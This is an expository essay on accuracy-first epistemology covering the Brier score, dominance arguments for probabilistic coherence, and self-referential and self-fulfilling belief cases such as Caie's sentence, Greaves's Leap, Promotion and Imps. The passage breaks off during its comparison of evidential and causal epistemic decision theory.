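# Self-reference and triviality in accuracy-first epistemology

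## How accuracy is measured and what it is meant to justify

Accuracy-first epistemology is a programme in the philosophy of rational belief that treats accuracy, or closeness to the truth, as the basic good for beliefs. Its supporters hold that the rules of rational belief are good because following them promotes accuracy. They agree with other philosophers that beliefs should also fit together and reflect the evidence, but think these virtues matter only because they promote accuracy. Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, treats the success of the whole programme as depending on this claim.

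The standard arguments work well for beliefs about coin tosses or tomorrow's weather. They face problems when an agent has beliefs about her own beliefs, or about anything her beliefs help to bring about, because what is true then varies with what she believes. Rules that reward accuracy can then favour beliefs that look irrational, or they can fail to separate permitted beliefs from forbidden ones, which philosophers call triviality.

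A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and a credence function assigns a credence to every proposition the agent has an opinion about. A possible world here is a consistent way of making each of those propositions true or false. An agent with opinions only about p and not-p has two worlds to consider. A credence function is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability: no credence is below 0, a proposition that must be true gets 1, and when A and B exclude each other, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B. If this agent is coherent, her credences in p and not-p add up to 1.

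The older argument for coherent credences is that an agent whose credences violate the probability axioms, and who bets as they recommend, will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), Joyce objected that this gives a prudential reason for coherence but leaves open whether incoherent credences are flawed as representations of the world. He wanted an argument from accuracy alone, so he needed a way to measure accuracy.

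### The Brier score and strict propriety

A full belief is either right or wrong, but Joyce thought credences should be judged by how close they come to the truth. He borrowed a comparison between guesses and estimates from Richard Jeffrey. A guess that a batter will get two hits in ten attempts is wrong if he gets three, whereas an estimate of 3.27 hits can never be exactly right but may be closer than anyone else's. On Joyce's account, a credence is an estimate of a truth value, where true counts as 1 and false as 0.

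The usual measure of the inaccuracy of such estimates is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. It is the sum, over all the propositions, of the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, so lower scores are better. Some authors use the average instead of the sum, which doesn't change the ranking of credence functions over the same propositions.

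Calibration is a worse measure of accuracy than the Brier score, because credences that are further from the truth can be better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, say, 70% of the things she believes to degree 0.7 are true. Suppose there are four propositions, two true and two false. Credence 0.5 in all four is perfectly calibrated, since half of them are true. Credences of 1 in both truths and 0.1 and 0 in the falsehoods are slightly miscalibrated, although each is nearer the truth than 0.5 is. The Brier score correctly ranks the second set as more accurate, giving it 0.01 and the first set 1.00.

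The Brier score also has a property called strict propriety, on which most of the later arguments rest. Suppose an agent has credence c in a proposition and wants to know how inaccurate some credence x in it is likely to be. She weights the score x would get in each world by her credence in that world and adds. The result is the expected inaccuracy of x:

E(x) = c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x² = x² − 2cx + c

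E(x) = (x − c)² + c(1 − c)

The term c(1 − c) does not involve x, and the square is zero only when x = c, so her own credence has a lower expected inaccuracy than any other. If c = 0.7, for example, the expected score is 0.21 for x = 0.7, 0.22 for x = 0.8 and 0.30 for x = 1. The scores for separate propositions add, so the same holds for a whole coherent credence function. A score is strictly proper if every coherent credence function has a lower expected inaccuracy than any other, calculated using that function's own credences. This definition assumes that the truth does not depend on which credences the agent has.

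Some natural-looking measures of inaccuracy are unsuitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives the example of adding up the gaps between credences and truth values without squaring them. Suppose exactly one of three propositions is true. Credence 1/3 in each is coherent and has a total gap of 4/3 in every world. Credence 0 in each is incoherent, because it rules out every possibility, but its total gap is only 1, so an accuracy argument built on this measure would support incoherence.

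### The dominance argument for coherence

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p. Her Brier score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 if p is true and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if p is false. If she had credence 0.5 in each, her score would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either world. Lower scores are more accurate, so she can see that the second pair is more accurate without knowing anything about p. One credence function accuracy-dominates another when it is more accurate in every possible world.

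To find the better pair, let a and b be the credences in p and not-p, and let e = a + b − 1 be the amount by which their sum differs from 1. Subtracting e/2 from each credence gives a coherent pair whose score is lower by exactly e²/2 in both worlds. The examples below show three incoherent pairs and their corrected versions. The second comes from Joyce, and the third from Pettigrew (2015), in *Accuracy and the Credence-Belief Connection*.

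| Credences in p, not-p | Score if p true | Score if p false | Coherent repair | Score if p true | Score if p false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.7, 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

Bruno de Finetti had proved the general result for the Brier score, as a theorem about a betting game. Joyce turned it into an argument about belief. He began with the norm that a rational agent must strive for credences that, in her best judgement, are at least as accurate as any she might have instead. He then set six conditions on any reasonable measure of inaccuracy, one of which is that moving a single credence closer to the truth, with the rest unchanged, always lowers inaccuracy. He proved that under any measure meeting all six, for each incoherent credence function, some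 coherent one dominates it.

One of the six conditions turned out to be stronger than Joyce's defence of it. If two different credence functions are equally inaccurate in a world, he required the one halfway between them to be strictly less inaccurate. Patrick Maher pointed out that Joyce's reasons only show that the midpoint should be no worse, and that with this weaker condition the proof fails for some measures. Later versions mostly start from strict propriety instead. Pettigrew sets the argument out like this:

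- Veritism: accuracy is the only source of epistemic value for a state of belief.
- Strict propriety: a continuous, strictly proper score measures the inaccuracy of a credence function.
- Dominance: it is irrational to adopt an option if some alternative is better in every world, provided nothing dominates that alternative in turn.
- The theorem: for every incoherent credence function there is a coherent one that is more accurate in every world, and for a coherent one there is no rival that does at least as well in every world.

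It follows that a rational agent's credences are coherent. The dominance premise needs its proviso because of cases like one in which an agent will receive whatever sum they name. For any sum, the agent could have named a larger one, so the mere existence of a better option cannot make a choice irrational. The second half of the theorem satisfies the proviso, and that half follows from strict propriety. If a rival did at least as well as a coherent function in every world, its expected inaccuracy could not be higher than the coherent function's, whichever credences were used to weight the worlds. But strict propriety implies that it is higher when the worlds are weighted by the coherent function's own credences.

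The argument has known limits even where belief has no effect on truth. The standard theorems cover agents with opinions about finitely many propositions, a restriction Nielsen regards as serious and tries to lift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports another objection, from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, about evidence. Suppose the agent in the last row of the table knows that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and p is the proposition that it will. Her evidence supports her credence of 0.7. Every pair that dominates hers by the Brier score gives heads some other credence, so it seems she can gain accuracy only by giving up the one credence she had right. The objection relies on the difference between being closer to the truth in every world and being better supported by the evidence. Joyce and Pettigrew have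 both replied to it.

### Expected accuracy and learning from evidence

Coherence concerns credences at one time, and conditionalization is the usual rule for changing them. Under this rule, when an agent learns E and nothing stronger, her new credence in X should be her old credence in X given E, which is her old credence in "X and E" divided by her old credence in E. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, defended the rule by arguing that it has the best expected accuracy of any way of responding to evidence, as judged before the evidence arrives.

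One accuracy argument for conditionalization assumes a strictly proper score and a rational agent who picks the plan with the highest expected accuracy by her present, coherent credences. She knows in advance that exactly one proposition on a given list is true and that she will learn which one. A plan must give the same response in any two worlds where she would get the same evidence, because otherwise she could not carry it out. Under these assumptions, the plans with the highest expected accuracy are exactly those that conditionalize on whichever proposition she learns, provided she initially gave it positive credence.

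For example, suppose someone is about to learn whether a fair die landed even or odd, and the proposition of interest is that it landed six. Conditionalizing takes her credence from 1/6 to 1/3 if the number is even and to 0 if it is odd. The expected Brier score for this one credence is then ½ × 2/9 + ½ × 0 = 0.111. Staying at 1/6 either way has an expected score of 0.139, and moving to 1/2 on "even" and 0 on "odd" has an expected score of 0.125. The general proof also splits a plan's expected score into one part for each thing the agent might learn. Within each part, strict propriety ensures that the conditional credence has the best expected score.

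Joyce avoided expected accuracy in his argument. An expectation weights worlds by credences, and he thought this only makes sense if those credences are already coherent, so using it to establish coherence would be circular. Greaves and Wallace could use expected accuracy because they took coherence for granted. Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew later gave a dominance argument for updating as well, in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2020). They add the score of the agent's initial credences to the score of the credences her plan gives her. If the plan departs from conditionalization, some other combination of initial credences and plan has a better total in every world.

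### The independence premise

All of these arguments also assume that adopting a credence does not change whether the proposition is true, a premise the lists above leave out. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein state the corresponding condition for probabilities, that the probability of each state of the world must not depend on what the agent does or, here, on which credences she adopts. They note that early accuracy-first work presupposed this condition. Practical decision theory needs it too. Even if a student would rather not have studied whether she passes or fails, it does not follow that she should not study, because studying affects whether she passes.

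The table shows what goes wrong in the epistemic version. The coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 beats 0.7 and 0.6 if p is true, and beats it again if p is false. But suppose p would be true if the agent adopted the incoherent pair and false if she adopted the coherent one. Then her real choice is between a score of 0.45 and a score of 0.605, and incoherence wins. (The opening example happens to be immune, because 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.52 in both worlds and its repair 0.50 in both.)

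Once belief can affect truth there are two ways to score a credence, and Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, supplies the names. A consequentialist rule scores a credence by how accurate it would be if the agent adopted it, counting the effects of adopting it on what is true. A non-consequentialist rule scores every credence against the same fixed worlds and ignores what adopting it would change. For a single proposition under the Brier score, let t(x) be the probability that the proposition is true if the agent adopts credence x. The two expected scores are:

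Consequentialist: t(x)(1 − x)² + (1 − t(x))x²

Non-consequentialist: c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x²

Evidential decision theorists interpret t(x) as the agent's credence in the proposition on the supposition that she has credence x in it, while causal decision theorists count only what having that credence would cause. If the proposition is both evidentially and causally independent of her credence, t(x) equals c for every x, so the two formulas are identical and the rules cannot disagree.

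Dominance also has a non-consequentialist and a consequentialist version. The non-consequentialist version compares the accuracy of credences at each world, including worlds where the agent does not have the credences being assessed. The consequentialist version compares their accuracy under each hypothesis about how the truth of p depends on the credences she adopts. When p does not depend on her credences, the only two hypotheses left are that p is true whatever she believes and that p is false whatever she believes. These match the two worlds, so the comparisons again coincide.

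When the premise fails, strict propriety holds only under the non-consequentialist rule. The consequentialist score equals (x − t(x))² + t(x)(1 − t(x)). In the earlier algebra the last term was constant and could be ignored. Now it changes with x, so an agent can lower her expected score by adopting a credence that makes the outcome more predictable. Philosophers disagree about which kind of rule rationality requires. Some of the disputed cases involve sentences about the agent's own credences, whose truth depends on those credences as a matter of logic. The premise can also fail for ordinary psychological reasons.

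Carr takes an example from the television comedy *Arrested Development*, in which an out-of-work actor auditions for the part of a frightened prison inmate. If he believes he will get the part, he relaxes and no longer seems frightened. If he believes he won't, he is convincingly scared. Suppose that with a credence of 0.8 in getting the part, his chance of getting it is only 0.3. If we hold the probability of his being cast at 0.8 whatever credence he adopts, a credence of 0.8 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. If we include the effect of his confidence on the audition, the expected inaccuracy of 0.8 rises to 0.46, while that of 0.5 stays at 0.25 because a credence of 0.5 is equally inaccurate whether or not he is cast.

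## A sentence that is true only if you doubt it

An actor with better control of his face could avoid the problem in the audition case. Michael Caie, in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), described a case that self-control cannot fix, because the link between belief and truth is a matter of logic. It concerns a sentence about an agent's credence in that same sentence. Call the agent Annie, and call the sentence (∗):

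(∗) Annie's credence in (∗) is not at least 0.5.

(∗) is true if Annie's credence in it is 0.3, and false if her credence is 0.5 or 0.9. So (∗) is true if she leans towards disbelieving it and false if she leans towards believing it.

(∗) resembles the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", but the liar leads to a contradiction whichever truth value we give it. Mahtani explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* that (∗) can be true without contradiction. Annie's credence in (∗) settles its truth value, and the only difficulty is which credence she should have.

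Ordinary situations can have the same structure. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts an example from Hilary Greaves in which Alice is up for promotion. Her boss is insecure and promotes only people who seem to lack confidence, and Alice is very bad at pretending. She will therefore get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5. Alice would still need some degree of confidence about her promotion even if logicians banned sentences like (∗) from a formal language.

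### The most accurate credences are incoherent

Suppose Annie has opinions only about (∗) and its negation, with credences x and y. Her own credence in (∗) settles which of the two is true, so her Brier score depends on x and y alone:

If x < 0.5, (∗) is true and she scores (1 − x)² + y²

If x ≥ 0.5, (∗) is false and she scores x² + (1 − y)²

If she is coherent, y = 1 − x, and the two formulas become 2(1 − x)² and 2x². When x is below 0.5, her score is always above 0.50. When x is 0.5 or more, her score is lowest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.50. So the best coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. Certainty is the worst choice, because credences of 1 and 0 make (∗) false, credences of 0 and 1 make it true, and both pairs give the highest possible score, 2.

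Annie can do better if she gives up coherence. If her credence in (∗) is 0.5, (∗) is false, so its negation is true and her best credence in the negation is 1. This pair scores 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, half the score of the best coherent pair. No other pair does as well. Credences of 0.499 in (∗) and 0 in its negation come close, scoring 0.251, but raising the 0.499 to 0.5 would make (∗) false.

The result does not depend on squaring the gaps. Campbell-Moore credits Caie with an unpublished generalisation to every measure that is based only on the gaps between credences and truth values and improves whenever a gap shrinks. Annie's gap for (∗) is always at least 0.5, and her gap for the negation is at least 0. She reaches both minimums at once with a credence of 0.5 in (∗) and 1 in its negation.

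Under Caie's consequentialist criterion, an agent should have the credences that would be most accurate if she had them. The criterion requires Annie to have incoherent credences, so Caie concluded that rational agents sometimes ought to violate the probability axioms.

In Carr's yoga version, a student will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will is at most 0.5. A credence of 0.5 makes the proposition true, so the best credences are 0.5 in the proposition and 0 in its negation. These add up to 0.5, whereas Annie's add up to 1.5. The cases differ only in what happens at exactly 0.5, but that changes the recommended credence in the negation from 1 to 0.

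Caie also used introspection, the principle that an agent should be certain of facts about her own credences, to argue for incoherence. Suppose Annie is coherent and introspective. If her credence in (∗) is at least 0.5, she is certain that it is, so she is certain that (∗) is false, and coherence requires her credence in (∗) to be 0. If her credence is below 0.5, she is certain of that, so she is certain that (∗) is true, and her credence should be 1. Both cases end in contradiction, so she has to give up either coherence or introspection.

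### The same sentence in betting arguments

The betting argument for coherence also goes wrong when an agent bets on (∗). Suppose Annie's credence in (∗) is 0.6 and she bets accordingly. She will pay £0.60 for a ticket worth £1 if (∗) is true. But (∗) is false when her credence is 0.6, so she loses the £0.60. If her credence is 0.3, she will sell the same ticket for £0.30. (∗) is then true, so she pays out £1 and loses £0.70 overall. Every credence in (∗) exposes her to a certain loss on a single ticket, so a rule forbidding credences that do this would forbid all of them, including the coherent ones.

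Caie suggested a weaker rule, that an agent who cannot avoid such bets should, if possible, have the credences that minimise her possible loss. This rule gives the same answer as his accuracy criterion if Annie bets on one £1 ticket at a time. Campbell-Moore shows that her possible loss on each ticket is then the gap between her credence in the sentence and its truth value. With credence 0.5 in (∗) and 1 in its negation, she can lose £0.50 on a ticket for (∗) and nothing on a ticket for its negation, and no other pair of credences gives a smaller possible loss on either ticket. With credence 0.5 in both, she can lose £0.50 on either ticket.

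The agreement ends if she can also buy the two tickets together. With credences of 0.5 and 1, she would pay £1.50 for a pair that is certain to pay exactly £1. Only coherent credences avoid a loss on this package. Campbell-Moore proves that no credences minimise the loss both on the package and on each separate ticket, so a version of Caie's rule that covered every set of bets would recommend nothing. Caie discussed only the separate tickets, and a defender of his rule would have to explain why the package doesn't count. According to Campbell-Moore, Caie doesn't think betting arguments have normative force, so his case for incoherence rests mainly on accuracy and introspection.

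### What the dominance theorem compares

Joyce's theorem seems to contradict Caie. Annie's credences of 0.5 and 1 are incoherent, so by the theorem some coherent pair must be more accurate in every possible world. The repair described in the previous section gives 0.25 and 0.75, and the inaccuracy of this pair is 0.125 lower than that of Annie's pair whether (∗) is true or false. But if Annie adopted the new pair, her credence of 0.25 would make (∗) true, and her inaccuracy would be 1.125 instead of its present 0.25.

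Choosing a different rival doesn't help. To dominate Annie's pair, a rival has to score below 0.25 in the world where (∗) is false. This requires a credence in (∗) below 0.5, but if Annie had such a credence, (∗) would be true, so she could never get that score.

The theorem and Caie's criterion disagree because they count different scores:

| Scores counted | World | Score of 0.5, 1 | Score of 0.25, 0.75 | More accurate pair |
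| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | (∗) true | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| All | (∗) false | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Only those Annie could have | (∗) true | none | 1.125 | no comparison |
| Only those Annie could have | (∗) false | 0.25 | none | no comparison |

The theorem still holds if we count every score, and the mathematics allows us to do so. Carr notes that an accuracy measure takes a credence function and a world as separate inputs, so it gives a score even for a world where the agent has different credences or doesn't exist. But the comparison then depends on the scores of 1.25 and 0.125, neither of which Annie could get. It is hard to see why she should give up her actual score for one she would not get.

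One reason for ignoring such scores comes from a parallel with impossible worlds. The theorem holds only if no world makes a contradiction true. Dethier, in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, points out that admitting such a world changes which credence functions are dominated, so the argument for coherence needs a reason to exclude it. The natural reason is that nobody's beliefs will ever be judged in an impossible world. Annie's credence of 0.25 will never be judged in a world where (∗) is false either, so the same reason seems to exclude the scores that save the theorem. Dethier thinks this reason excludes too much even when it is used only against contradictions. It would also exclude worlds where water is not H₂O, if those are impossible too, and so would make it irrational to be unsure of water's composition before doing any chemistry.

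But if we drop the scores Annie could not have, we may be unable to compare any two credence functions for dominance. A fully described world includes Annie's credences, so she can't have credences of 0.25 and 0.75 in a world where they are 0.5 and 1. If each world specifies her whole credence function, then no two credence functions share a world, whether or not any of her beliefs are about (∗).

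The result depends on how we define dominance over an empty set of worlds. If one credence function dominates another whenever it is more accurate in every world they share, then each dominates the other, because there is no shared world to provide a counterexample. A rule against dominated credences would then forbid every credence function. Pettigrew's version forbids a dominated option only if nothing dominates the option that dominates it, so it would forbid none. If the definition requires at least one shared world, no credence function dominates any other, and both rules forbid none. The result is trivial in every case because the rule doesn't separate good credences from bad ones.

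Less detailed worlds would avoid this, but we can remove only so much detail. Carr, crediting Campbell-Moore, says that the states of the world must determine how accurate a credence is without also determining which credences the agent has. These demands conflict for (∗), because a state that determines whether (∗) is true also determines whether Annie's credence in it is below 0.5. The pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) can still be compared, because both belong to the state where (∗) is false, but neither shares a state with (0.25, 0.75).

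Consequentialist dominance avoids this conflict because it compares credences under hypotheses about dependence instead of at states of the world. For (∗) there is only one such hypothesis, that (∗) is true if Annie's credence in it is below 0.5 and false otherwise. Under this hypothesis each pair has one score, the one Annie would get by adopting it, and the pair 0.5 and 1 scores best. This makes dominance informative again, but it gives Caie's verdict, not Joyce's.

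### Two defences of coherence

One defence of the theorem is that it evaluates the credences themselves, not Annie's having them. Only Annie is unable to have credences of 0.25 in (∗) and 0.75 in its negation while (∗) is false. If her credence made (∗) false, her friend Bob could have those credences, and he would score 0.125.

Mahtani makes a similar suggestion about a related argument. Bas van Fraassen had argued that a rational agent's credences must be coherent because it must at least be possible for them to be calibrated, meaning that they match the frequency of truths among relevantly similar sentences. Caie showed that no credence in (∗) can meet this standard. If Annie's credence in every sentence like (∗) is 0.3, all of them are true, and if it is 0.7, none of them are. Mahtani compares (∗) with a sentence such as "S does not have any beliefs", which is consistent although it would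 be false if S believed it. She thinks S's full beliefs should be judged by whether their contents are consistent, and that van Fraassen could similarly ask only whether a set of credences could be calibrated, not whether it could be calibrated while Annie holds it.

Caie replied that this was the best way to save the calibration argument and that it would support coherence, but he worried about its motivation. He found it hard to see why we should care whether credences can be calibrated unless calibration is a goal the agent ought to strive for. The same question arises for accuracy, because the goal of being accurate seems to give Annie no reason to prefer credences that would be accurate only if somebody else held them.

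In a reply to Caie from 2013, which Carr discusses, Joyce instead evaluated the act of adopting credences separately from the credences that result. Decision theorists make a similar distinction about actions. Someone might do well to take a pill that will make her choose irrationally tomorrow, if the reward is large enough, but her choice will still be irrational. On this view, we could advise Annie to adopt 0.5 and 1 and still criticise her for having them. The distinction lets us keep coherence as a requirement and accept Caie's calculation, but it means the most accurate credences Annie could have are irrational, so accuracy alone cannot explain what is wrong with them.

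### What else Caie's criterion would require

Campbell-Moore answered Caie in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence? A Reply to Michael Caie* (2015). In the abstract (on PhilPeople), she objects that his criterion conflicts with betting considerations, depends on the choice of scoring rule and leads to failures of introspection. She developed these objections and added others in her thesis. She leaves Annie's case alone and changes the self-referential sentence to see what else the criterion would require.

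The failure of introspection is awkward for Caie, because he had used introspection to argue for incoherence. Suppose Annie's only opinion is about the sentence "Annie's credence in this sentence is at most 0.5". Caie's criterion requires a credence of exactly 0.5, which makes the sentence true and gives a Brier score of 0.25. But an introspective agent with that credence would be certain that her credence is at most 0.5, so she would have credence 1 in the sentence. Campbell-Moore concludes that giving up coherence does not make introspection compatible with Caie's criterion.

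The criterion can also require different credences in obviously equivalent sentences. Suppose Annie has opinions about (∗) and about "(∗) or (∗)". Both are true or both are false, so any coherent agent would give them equal credence, and Annie's best score would then be 0.50. She would score 0.25 with a credence of 0.5 in (∗) and 0 in "(∗) or (∗)", because both would be false. Campbell-Moore credits this kind of example to Benja Fallenstein.

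Another example is the sentence "Annie's credence in this sentence is above −0.25 and below 0.5". If negative credences are allowed, her best choice is −0.25, which makes the sentence false and gives an inaccuracy of only 0.0625. In the standard argument, accuracy rules out negative credences, because raising one to 0 brings it closer to both possible truth values. Under Caie's criterion, we would need some other reason to ban them.

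More generally, for a very wide range of incoherent credences, the criterion requires exactly those credences for some sentence. Suppose we want it to require 0.8 in a sentence S and 0.6 in not-S, a pair that scores 0.40 if S is true. Let S be true if Annie has exactly those credences, or any pair that would score more than 0.40 if S were true, and false otherwise. Any other pair that would score 0.40 or less if S were true makes S false, and so scores more than 0.61. Every remaining pair makes S true and scores more than 0.40. So 0.8 and 0.6 gets a lower score than any other pair, and the criterion requires it.

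With the summed Brier score, the same method works for any pair of credences that would score less than 0.50 in one of the two worlds, if the language can express the necessary sentence. Campbell-Moore proves a more limited version for a formal language that cannot express all such sentences. She infers that the criterion does not support replacing the probability axioms with a weaker set, because it can require credences that are close enough to the truth, whatever pattern they follow.

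The scoring rule matters as well. Campbell-Moore considers a sentence that is true if Annie's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and her credence in its negation is at least 0.2. The two serious candidates are credences of 0.5 in the sentence and 0 in its negation, or 0.6 and 0.2, and both pairs make the sentence true. The Brier score favours the second pair, with a penalty of 0.20 against 0.25. The total unsquared gap between credences and truth values favours the first, at 0.50 against 0.60. That gap is also Annie's total possible loss on single £1 tickets, so the accuracy criterion and the betting rule now favour different credences.

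One could reply that the unsquared gap was never a good measure of accuracy, as it isn't strictly proper. But the logarithmic score is strictly proper, and it sides with the unsquared gap. This score adds up −ln(c) for each truth and −ln(1 − c) for each falsehood, where c is the credence, and it gives 0.693 for 0.5 and 0 against 0.734 for 0.6 and 0.2. (Campbell-Moore's thesis has the logarithmic score agreeing with the Brier score here, but the arithmetic goes the other way.)

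### Whether these results discredit the criterion

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Someone who already accepts that Annie should violate the probability axioms has little reason to be more troubled by negative credences or unequal credences in equivalent sentences, since these violate the same axioms. The conflict with betting matters little to Caie if betting arguments have no force. The failure of introspection matters more, because it removes one of his own reasons for preferring incoherence.

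The standard argument partly shares the problem of dependence on the scoring rule. Which coherent credences dominate an incoherent set can depend on the measure, and Campbell-Moore notes that the available replies are much the same in both cases. One could defend a single correct measure, for example, or let the right measure vary from agent to agent. But the standard argument's general conclusion, that credences should be coherent, follows under every continuous strictly proper score. Under Caie's criterion, changing the score can change which credences are rational, so Caie needs a single correct measure more than Joyce does.

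Campbell-Moore rejects the criterion, but she claims only that her results make the traditional approach more tenable. In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie is not convinced that rational incoherence refutes the consequentialist view. He compares the view to consequentialism in ethics, where a simple principle gives sensible verdicts in most central cases and startling ones in a few, and it is hard to say whether the startling verdicts are counterexamples or discoveries. The paper's main objection is that the view fails to give useful verdicts in a much wider class of cases.

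Rejecting the criterion also causes problems for Annie. Campbell-Moore prefers to ask which credences look most accurate given the ones the agent has now. If Annie's credences are 1/3 and 2/3 and she knows it, she can work out that (∗) is true, so credences of 1 and 0 look best to her. Once she adopts them, (∗) is false and credences of 0 and 1 look best. Adopting those makes (∗) true again, so she always has a reason to revise her credences. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that she should suspend judgement instead, which means giving up the assumption that she must have a precise credence in (∗).

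Carr thinks cases like Annie's favour neither side, because incoherence and instability are both unattractive. She thinks beliefs that make themselves true are a better test, because a believer can be uncertain in those cases without seeming at all irrational.

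## Beliefs that make themselves true

In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves treated forming a credence as if it were choosing an action whose only payoff is accuracy. She applied this approach to a series of cases in which a person's credences affect what is true, and compared the results with ordinary judgements about which credences are rational.

### Leap and Promotion

In Leap, Bob is about to try to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of succeeding is also x. A credence of 0.3 gives him a 30% chance, and a credence of 0.9 gives him a 90% chance. Putting x in place of t(x) in the consequentialist formula gives his expected Brier score:

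E(x) = x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)

The score is worst at x = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and it falls to 0 at both ends. If Bob is certain he will make the jump, he will make it, and if he is certain he will fall, he will. Either way he is perfectly accurate, so accuracy gives him no reason to expect one outcome over the other. He has an excellent practical reason to be confident he will make it, but practical reasons don't count in accuracy-first epistemology.

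Two other rules are trivial in Leap because they permit any credence Bob might have. The first tells him to match his credence to his chance of success. Every credence passes this test because every credence in Leap is a fixed point, meaning that it still matches the probability of the event after he adopts it. The second, the non-consequentialist rule, holds his chance at whatever his present credence makes it, and so approves the credence he already has. The consequentialist rule at least forbids credences between 0 and 1, but it doesn't determine whether he should expect success or failure.

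Promotion is the case of Alice and her insecure boss. In Greaves's version the boss has no threshold. He responds gradually, so that if Alice's credence in being promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Her expected score is:

E(x) = (1 − x)(1 − x)² + x·x² = 3(x − ½)² + ¼

This has a single minimum of 0.25 at x = 0.5. If she is certain either way, she is guaranteed to be wrong and gets the worst possible score, 1. A credence of 0.5 is also the only fixed point. If Alice also has a credence in not being promoted, her best pair is 0.5 and 0.5, which is coherent, unlike the pair that Caie's criterion required of Annie.

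Even if there is a fixed point, Alice may not find it. Suppose she starts at 0.8, works out that her chance is 0.2, and changes her credence to 0.2. Her chance is now 0.8, so she changes it back, and she can go on like this forever. If she instead moved her credence halfway towards the chance, she would reach the fixed point, 0.5, in one step.

Suppose an employee's boss will promote her exactly when her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5. Then there is no fixed point, meaning no credence that equals her chance of promotion, because that chance drops from 1 to 0 when her credence reaches 0.5. If the chance instead changed continuously with her credence, the two would have to be equal somewhere, since the chance cannot be lower than a credence of 0 or higher than a credence of 1.

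| Case | Chance of the event at credence x | Fixed points | Most accurate credence | Its expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leap | x | every credence | 0 and 1, tied | 0 |
| Promotion, gradual boss | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Promotion, boss with a threshold | 1 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | 0.5 | 0.25 |

### Epistemic bribes

In the case called Imps, Emily is walking through a garden and plainly sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out to play. This chance is 100% if her credence is 0 and 50% if it is 1. Emily has to settle on eleven credences, one about the child she can see and one about each child in the summerhouse.

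If she believes what she sees, her credence about the visible child is perfectly accurate, but the best credence she can have about each of the other ten is 0.5. Her expected score is then 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she denies what she sees, that credence gets the worst score, 1, but she can be certain, correctly, that each of the ten will come out. Her total is then 1, so denial is much more accurate overall.

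Partial doubt would help her less. If she matches her ten other credences to the chance she has created, the total is:

E(x) = (1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

Her expected inaccuracy rises as x, her credence that there is a child in front of her, goes from 0 to 1. At x = 0.5, for example, it is 2.125. To get the best score, she must be certain that the child in front of her is not there.

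Philosophers call an offer like this an epistemic bribe, because the agent gains accuracy on some questions by holding a belief she can see is wrong on another. Denial always adds 1 to her total inaccuracy and removes 0.25 for each child in the summerhouse, so it lowers the total if there are more than four of them. In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen uses a simplified version with five children, the smallest number for which this happens. The average inaccuracy over the six credences is then about 0.21 for honesty and 0.17 for denial.

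Accuracy is not trivial in Imps, because it picks out one set of credences as best, but that set contradicts Emily's evidence. In Leap, Bob can't go against his evidence in this way, because it doesn't favour any particular credence. The problem is that two opposite credences tie for best. In the case of the boss with a threshold, Alice, like Annie, always has a reason to revise her credence, so the advice she gets is definite but keeps changing. Only the tie in Leap is triviality. Alice's case would also become trivial if we required a permitted credence to be stable, because that would forbid every credence she could have.

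### Causal and evidential versions

Greaves considered both an evidential and a causal version of epistemic decision theory. Let q be a set of credences, w a possible world, and I(q, w) the inaccuracy of q in w. Both theories tell the agent to minimise an expected inaccuracy, but they weight the worlds differently:

Evidential: the sum over w of P(w, given that she has q) × I(q, w)

Causal: the sum over w of P(w would be actual if she adopted q) × I(q, w)

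The theories agree about Leap, Promotion and Imps because in all three the agent knows that her credence causes the difference in the chances. They disagree when a credence is a sign of how things are but doesn't influence them. The standard case of this kind in practical decision theory is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, depending on what he expects the chooser to do. Greaves gave an epistemic counterpart of this problem.

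A small change to Imps produces the same structure. Suppose the children cannot read Emily's mind today, but last night they predicted very reliably whether she would deny what she sees. If they predicted denial, they decided to come out; otherwise, each tossed a coin and is now bound by the result. The evidential theory still recommends denial, because Emily should expect a score close to 1 if she denies what she sees and close to 2.5 if she is honest.

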